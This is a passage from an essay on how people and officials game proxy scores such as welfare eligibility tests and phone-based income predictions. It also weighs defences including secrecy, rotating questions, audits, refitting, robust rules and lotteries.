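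Camacho and Conover also found about 415,000 people whose families' answers were suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same town and month. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of respondents in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people on a single day, all with the same score (31), supervisor and data-entry clerk. This suggests that officials did much of the gaming. The excess below the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were closer, so a family's score may have depended partly on local politics. A poor family in an honestly run town could then rank behind a better-off family elsewhere.

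In Georgia, the initial assessments show no such excess. Households with scores just above 65,000 get much less money than those just below, and they can ask for a new assessment after a year. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2022), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, found that the share asking for one jumps by 20 percentage points at that score, from a base of 10%. Final scores then bunch below it. The households that responded to the cutoff had slightly lower earnings than others near it, so they were not simply better-off households cheating the poor. Some may have been correcting real mistakes, but households have no reason to report mistakes that benefit them, so even honest requests distort the order.

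People may change what they report without changing what they own. In a national experiment in Indonesia, the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to its poverty census in randomly chosen provinces. In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces were 15% less likely to report owning one (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020, *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*). Television sales did not fall, and the difference in reporting had disappeared a year later. Adding questions about mobile phone SIM cards had no detectable effect. The separate survey did not affect anyone's benefits, so these results do not show how many people lied in the census.

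In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight directly measured how hard it is to game a proxy. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, and paid them to change particular habits. Participants could easily send more texts but found it harder to get more incoming calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th, the same ratio as between Iris and Hugo.

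The app then offered people money if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Revealing an ordinary prediction rule raised its average error by 23%. A rule that gave less weight to easily changed habits had an average error only about 8% higher than the ordinary rule had when it was secret. However, phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income even before anyone gamed it, so the experiment is better evidence about how people respond to a score than about how much a good ranking would worsen.

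### Defences and what they cost

Many governments publish their questions but keep the formula secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrets leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Secrecy also makes it hard for people to challenge mistakes, and may conflict with laws that entitle them to an explanation. People still try to improve their scores when the rule is secret. When the Kenyan app hid its rule, people trying to look like high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. These estimates were very imprecise, but they support efforts such as *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) to replace the perfectly rational people of the standard model with more realistic ones.

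Rotating the criteria makes it harder for households to prepare for them. Indonesia repeated 26 of its 29 questions about possessions from one census to the next, so households could easily guess the next questions. A government that changed more questions would have to give up some of its best predictors, collect new data to weight the replacements, and accept that scores from different years were no longer comparable.

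Random audits can deter false answers, but only if the expected penalty is large enough. Suppose a false answer is worth $500, and a household caught by an audit loses that money and pays a fine. If the government audits 5% of households, the fine has to exceed $9,500 to make lying unprofitable on average. The Georgian households in the study lived on about $100 a month, so few could pay it. With a $500 fine, the government would have to audit more than half of households. Audits also produce accurate records that can improve the score, so a smaller number of audits may still be justified. Other monitoring may also help. In Colombia, the excess below the cutoff tended to be smaller in towns with more community organisations and newspaper readers.

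Refitting the model on recent data lets it adapt to gaming, but the organisation has to use an outdated ranking until new outcomes arrive. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that repeated refitting could converge slowly or not at all. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method that finds a stable model with exponentially fewer deployments than equally general earlier methods, although a stable model is not necessarily a good one.

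An organisation can instead account for gaming when it designs the rule, as was done with the more robust Kenyan rule. That rule was slightly less accurate when nobody had a reason to game it, and it required an experiment to measure the costs of gaming. Asking experts may be a cheaper substitute for the experiment. Their estimates of the costs correlated at 0.75 with the measured ones, although they generally thought gaming was easier than it was.

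Less strict selection limits the damage from extreme errors and reduces the reward for reaching the very top. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result for AI agents that pursue a flawed proxy. Some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, no matter how little information about the true goal a proxy is allowed to contain. The theorem does not cover how strictly an organisation should select people.

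One practical option is to draw lots among a larger group of high scorers. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.5, selecting 1% of people by lottery from the top 10%, instead of taking the top 1%, lowers their average true target from 1.33 to 0.88 standard deviations above the mean. But for the employer with ten clerical slips and ten places to fill, a lottery among the top 1,000 raises the expected merit of those selected from 50 to 94.6.
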